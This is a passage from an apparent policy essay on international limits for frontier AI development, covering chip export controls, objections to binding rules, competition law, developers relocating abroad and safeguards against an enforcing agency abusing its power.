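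An incident channel might reduce the suspicion that keeps willing competitors racing. It would not restrain a developer who wanted to race anyway.

The United States limits only China's computing power. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Export controls give officials practice in tracing chips, which a joint limit would require, but China has little reason to help verify a system meant to keep it behind.

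### Objections to binding rules

Rules can protect the companies that help write them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy that the federal framework for reviewing frontier models was secret. A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Even public rules can favour large companies, which can spread the cost of an audit over more revenue. Applying the rules only above a high computing threshold would exempt most small developers, but it would not help a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

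If the leading companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they might also break competition law. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. This legal risk is a reason for governments to set any limit themselves, and to restrict it to research and safety rather than prices or output.

The objection that rules bind only those who agree to them applies to the accord, which a company can avoid by not signing. A rule on chips would affect Boris even if he disagreed with it, because he can't do without them. Nvidia signed the accord, but the four layers cover a company's own models, not its customers. If governments allowed chip makers to supply only developers that had passed an outside audit, Boris could not refuse the audit and still get the chips he needs to compete.

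Boris might instead move abroad. He could register a company elsewhere in a week, but he would still need a data centre, electricity and chips. In November Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres outside the country. His reasons were commercial, but the same power could stop developers from escaping a safety rule. The EU's rules apply to anyone who sells a model in Europe, wherever the developer is based. None of this would apply to a Chinese developer that sold only at home. Other governments would have to persuade China to join, restrict its access to chips or threaten sabotage.

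The most serious objection is that the enforcer could abuse its power. A government that controlled an agency able to inspect and stop every large training run could halt its rivals while exempting its own project. In its letter, the coalition already objects to a confidential process that gives the federal government "priority access" to frontier systems. Boris might also find it easier to take over such an agency than to beat it.

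States can reduce this danger by limiting what the enforcer can do. Inspectors can count chips and check how they are used without receiving copies of the models. Rivals can take part in each other's inspections, and states can forbid the agency to train its own models. The agency could still delay a competitor with false accusations, so developers would need a quick way to appeal. These protections work best if the rules take effect while several states and companies are still strong enough to object to abuses.
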